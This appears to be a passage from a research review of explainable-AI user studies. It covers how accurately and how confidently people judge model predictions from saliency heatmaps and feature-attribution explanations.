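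d′ = z(share of correct predictions accepted) − z(share of wrong predictions accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the CUE experiment:

d′ = z(0.696) − z(0.668) ≈ 0.51 − 0.43 = 0.08

A d′ of 0 would mean people could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones at all. The 2024 experiment led by the same first author is a useful comparison.

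| Experiment | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUE, all heatmaps | 69.6% | 66.8% | 0.08 |
| 2024 experiment, Grad-CAM | 78% | 58% | 0.57 |
| 2024 experiment, SHAP | 34% | 22% | 0.36 |

In the 2024 study, participants had some ability to tell right from wrong predictions with either type of map. Participants in the CUE experiment had almost none. Being more sceptical would not have helped them, because with a d′ of 0.08 even the best cutoff for accepting predictions gives an accuracy of only 51.6%. The d′ values come from group averages, which can slightly understate people's ability if some accept predictions much more readily than others.

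Participants' confidence (73%) exceeded their accuracy (51.4%) by about 22 points, but this gap measures their overconfidence only if they used the confidence scale as a probability. On such a scale, someone who knows they are guessing between two answers should report 50%. Some participants may instead have taken 0% to mean "no idea", or used 70% loosely to mean "fairly sure". Their confidence was too high on any of these readings, but we can't say exactly by how much.

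The averages also do not show resolution. An overall average of 73% could mean that participants were 80% confident when right and 66% confident when wrong, or that they were equally confident in both cases.

Of the 455 participants, 263 (58%) reported intermediate or advanced experience with explainable AI, 131 called themselves beginners and 61 had no experience. The paper does not compare these groups, even in an appendix, although its data could answer the question well. By the standard power formula, a comparison of the 263 with the other 192 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 percentage points in accuracy or 4 points in confidence.

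The scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points, less than the 12.5 expected if everyone had flipped a coin for each of the 16 questions. This is partly because people who accept nearly every prediction all score close to 50%. A large group of skilled readers would have widened the spread, so this rough comparison suggests that the experienced participants were probably not much more accurate than the rest, though they may still have been more confident.

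The paper compares the 78 people who reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness, with the 377 who did not. Those with an impairment were less confident and found the task harder, but were no less accurate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person without an impairment would be the more confident of the two about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Both groups' accuracy was close to chance, so the lower confidence was more appropriate.

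The gap in confidence looked larger with Cividis and Coolwarm than with BWR, which would be surprising for Cividis. However, the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm do not match the group sizes in the paper. They would fit groups about a quarter as large, so the differences between colour scales may be due to chance.

The evidence does not support Labarta and colleagues' conclusion that they validated CUE by showing that changing a heatmap's legibility affected how well people could understand it. The significant differences were between people with and without impairments, who may differ in other ways, and the paper reports no direct test of whether confidence or effort differed between colour scales. The researchers also treated effort as a measure of perception and confidence as a measure of comprehension, but a task can feel hard because the conclusion is difficult to draw, even when the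 heatmap is easy to see.

CUE also assumes that trouble in an early step carries over to later ones, but people who struggled to perceive the heatmap did not judge predictions less accurately than others. The researchers describe accuracy as "decoupled" from the earlier steps. If anything, this counts against CUE, but the evidence is weak because people without impairments were already so close to chance that those with impairments could hardly have done worse.

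### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) directly compared confidence in right and wrong answers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In one training set the caption always named the object, while in others random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the captions would do badly, so the results showed roughly what each network used.

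Fifty people studied maps for one of two networks, made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They correctly identified which of the two was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated a similar share of right and wrong answers "very confident", so their confidence was little or no guide to whether an answer was right. With only 300 answers, the margin of error on the 52% is at least 6 points, so participants may have done somewhat better than guessing.

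For cabs, the network whose training captions were always correct relied more on the picture, but participants thought it relied more on the caption. Knowing the dataset might have made this mistake worse. Someone who knew that every cab in the training set carried the word "cab" would have had good reason to suspect a shortcut. They would probably have taken highlighting on the caption as confirmation and become more confident in the wrong answer. Seeing the results of the test without captions would have corrected their mistake.

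In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured how people reacted to maps and how well they could use them. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology and assigned each to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. Participants read how to interpret their type of map and had to pass a short comprehension test. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three maps for one ImageNet class, estimated how often ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would get right. The averages below are for 166 people, with satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5.

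| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about images | Satisfaction with the maps | Trust in the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.98 | 3.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.91 | 3.34 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.87 | 3.41 |

People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM also led to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but not significantly fewer than Guided Backpropagation. Participants' satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods, so these ratings did not show which maps were more useful to them.

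Participants' trust in Guided Backpropagation is the most worrying result, because the method's maps barely change when most of a network's layers contain random weights. A reader who knew this would have reason to trust those maps less than Grad-CAM maps. But participants trusted the two about equally, with a difference of 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.33).

In a study by Kares and colleagues, 96% of participants agreed after the instructions and two practice rounds that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. They then got well over a third of their predictions about images wrong. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, but always predicting that the network was right would have been wrong only as often as the network was, which could be less than half the time. All participants received instructions and maps, so the study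 cannot show whether either caused the high self-ratings.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the 2026 experiment with shifted heatmaps on time-series graphs, found a similar mismatch. Participants answered five rating questions about how satisfying the explanations were. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how well people predicted the AI's answers (0.24 at most, or about 6% of the variation). Ratings also fell more gradually than accuracy as the heatmaps got worse. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was clearest among the 23 people who did best with perfect heatmaps, but it was still only 0.21 to 0.33.

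How well confidence tracks accuracy may depend on the type of explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to work out the goals of AI agents that learn by trial and error. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for one type of explanation, but with lower accuracy for another.

### Do explanations make people feel they understand more than they do?

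Comparing people with and without an explanation shows whether the explanation changes their confidence. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, LRP maps raised accuracy by about 6 points and left confidence unchanged. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people feel they understood more, but they later did poorly when tested.

The study examined the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand a complicated system until they have to explain it. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of missing a payment. SHAP values coloured each cell red if it raised the risk or blue if it lowered it. The table was a heatmap, but every coloured region had a name, such as "education" or "credit history".

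Participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7. One group of 107 took part online. Another group of 40 took part by video call with a moderator and skipped the stage that had no explanations.

| Stage | Online group | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | 4.33 | not measured |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
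| After a test of their understanding | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the AI would predict. The online group answered 2.66 correctly on average and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The online group was more confident in its answers, although it scored slightly lower and spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8).

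Exploring the explanations raised the online group's rating by 0.42 points, and seeing the test results lowered it by about 1 point, leaving it below its starting level. This fits an illusion of understanding, but participants took no test before they saw the explanations, so their real understanding may also have improved. The final drop could partly be disappointment at a low score on a hard test, where most questions required choosing the correct risk range from five options.

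Writing down how the AI worked significantly lowered the moderated group's ratings, before anyone had told them how well they were doing. In the online group, the drop was small and not significant. The moderated participants spent more time on the writing, but they were also mostly students from one university mailing list, so it is unclear whether the effort explains the difference between the groups. Asking readers to write down what a map shows about the model might also expose gaps in their understanding.

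Almost two thirds of the online group said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Chromik and colleagues did not compare them with the rest, and they warn that the illusion may be stronger or weaker in professionals.

### The effect of knowledge on confidence

Few studies measure people's knowledge, confidence and accuracy together, and the closest ones used text or tables instead of images. Labarta and colleagues' 2024 experiment offers a hint. Most of those who rated their machine-learning experience thought it had helped, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

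*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experience with AI, age, gender or personality affects how people understand explanations. The 149 participants had 20 minutes to check online comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment, and a bar chart showed their weights. Participants then rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions testing that understanding, worth up to 15 points in total.

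Experience with AI predicted neither the rating nor the test score. Each extra point of experience, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a rating 0.07 points higher (p = 0.31) and a test score 0.13 points lower (p = 0.57). Older people and those more open to new ideas did somewhat worse on the test. The researchers conclude that tailoring explanations to fine details about the user may not be worthwhile.

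That conclusion about experience applies only to people like those in the sample. Nobody rated their experience above 6, and 95% of the ratings were between 1 and 4. The study therefore compared people who knew very little about AI with people who knew slightly more, and it cannot show how an engineer would differ from either group.

People's ratings of their understanding were unrelated to their test scores. The correlation was 0.014, and with 149 people the true value is unlikely to be above about 0.17. A single five-point rating is an imprecise measure, which would weaken any correlation, but people who rated their understanding higher did tend to trust the system more (0.204). Trust had no detectable relationship with the test scores (0.029).

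Other studies disagree about whether knowledge makes people overconfident. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people work on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

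This is weak evidence that knowing about AI causes overconfidence. Participants rated their own knowledge, so people who generally rate themselves highly would appear both knowledgeable and confident. They also filled in the questionnaire after solving the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have felt more expert. And judging a chatbot's answer to a logic problem requires different skills from reading a heatmap.

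An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning who receives the knowledge. *Knowing (Not) to Know* did this with 149 German real estate agents, who predicted the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of the predictions to an AI. Before they started, one group saw SHAP plots of how the AI used each feature, such as living space or year of construction, and three worked examples. The other group saw the examples without explanations. The first group therefore gained model knowledge, and the researchers measured both groups' confidence in their own predictions.

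| | Without the AI's logic | With the AI's logic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% | below 0.01 |
| Predictions within 10% of the listing price | 10.8% | 14.4% | 0.22 |
| Overconfidence (difference between the two) | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | below 0.01 |

Learning how the AI worked made the agents much less overconfident. About three quarters of this improvement came from lower confidence, and the rest came from a gain in accuracy that could be due to chance. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly, so the explanations seem to have made the agents doubt themselves without making the task look harder for everyone.

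A second experiment explored why this happens, with 200 finance and insurance professionals predicting whether borrowers would repay loans. Across the two experiments, the effect appeared only when the AI's logic differed from the participants' own. An agent who sees the AI give great weight to something she ignored has a reason to question her judgement, while one whose logic matches the AI's does not, even if both are wrong.

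If the same holds for attribution maps, a radiologist who learned that a classifier relies on different signs from hers might become less sure of her own diagnosis. That would be useful if the classifier had found a real sign of disease, but harmful if it was relying on a hospital tag. The real estate agents were badly overconfident, so almost any loss of confidence would have improved their calibration. The same loss would worsen the calibration of readers whose confidence is already about right.
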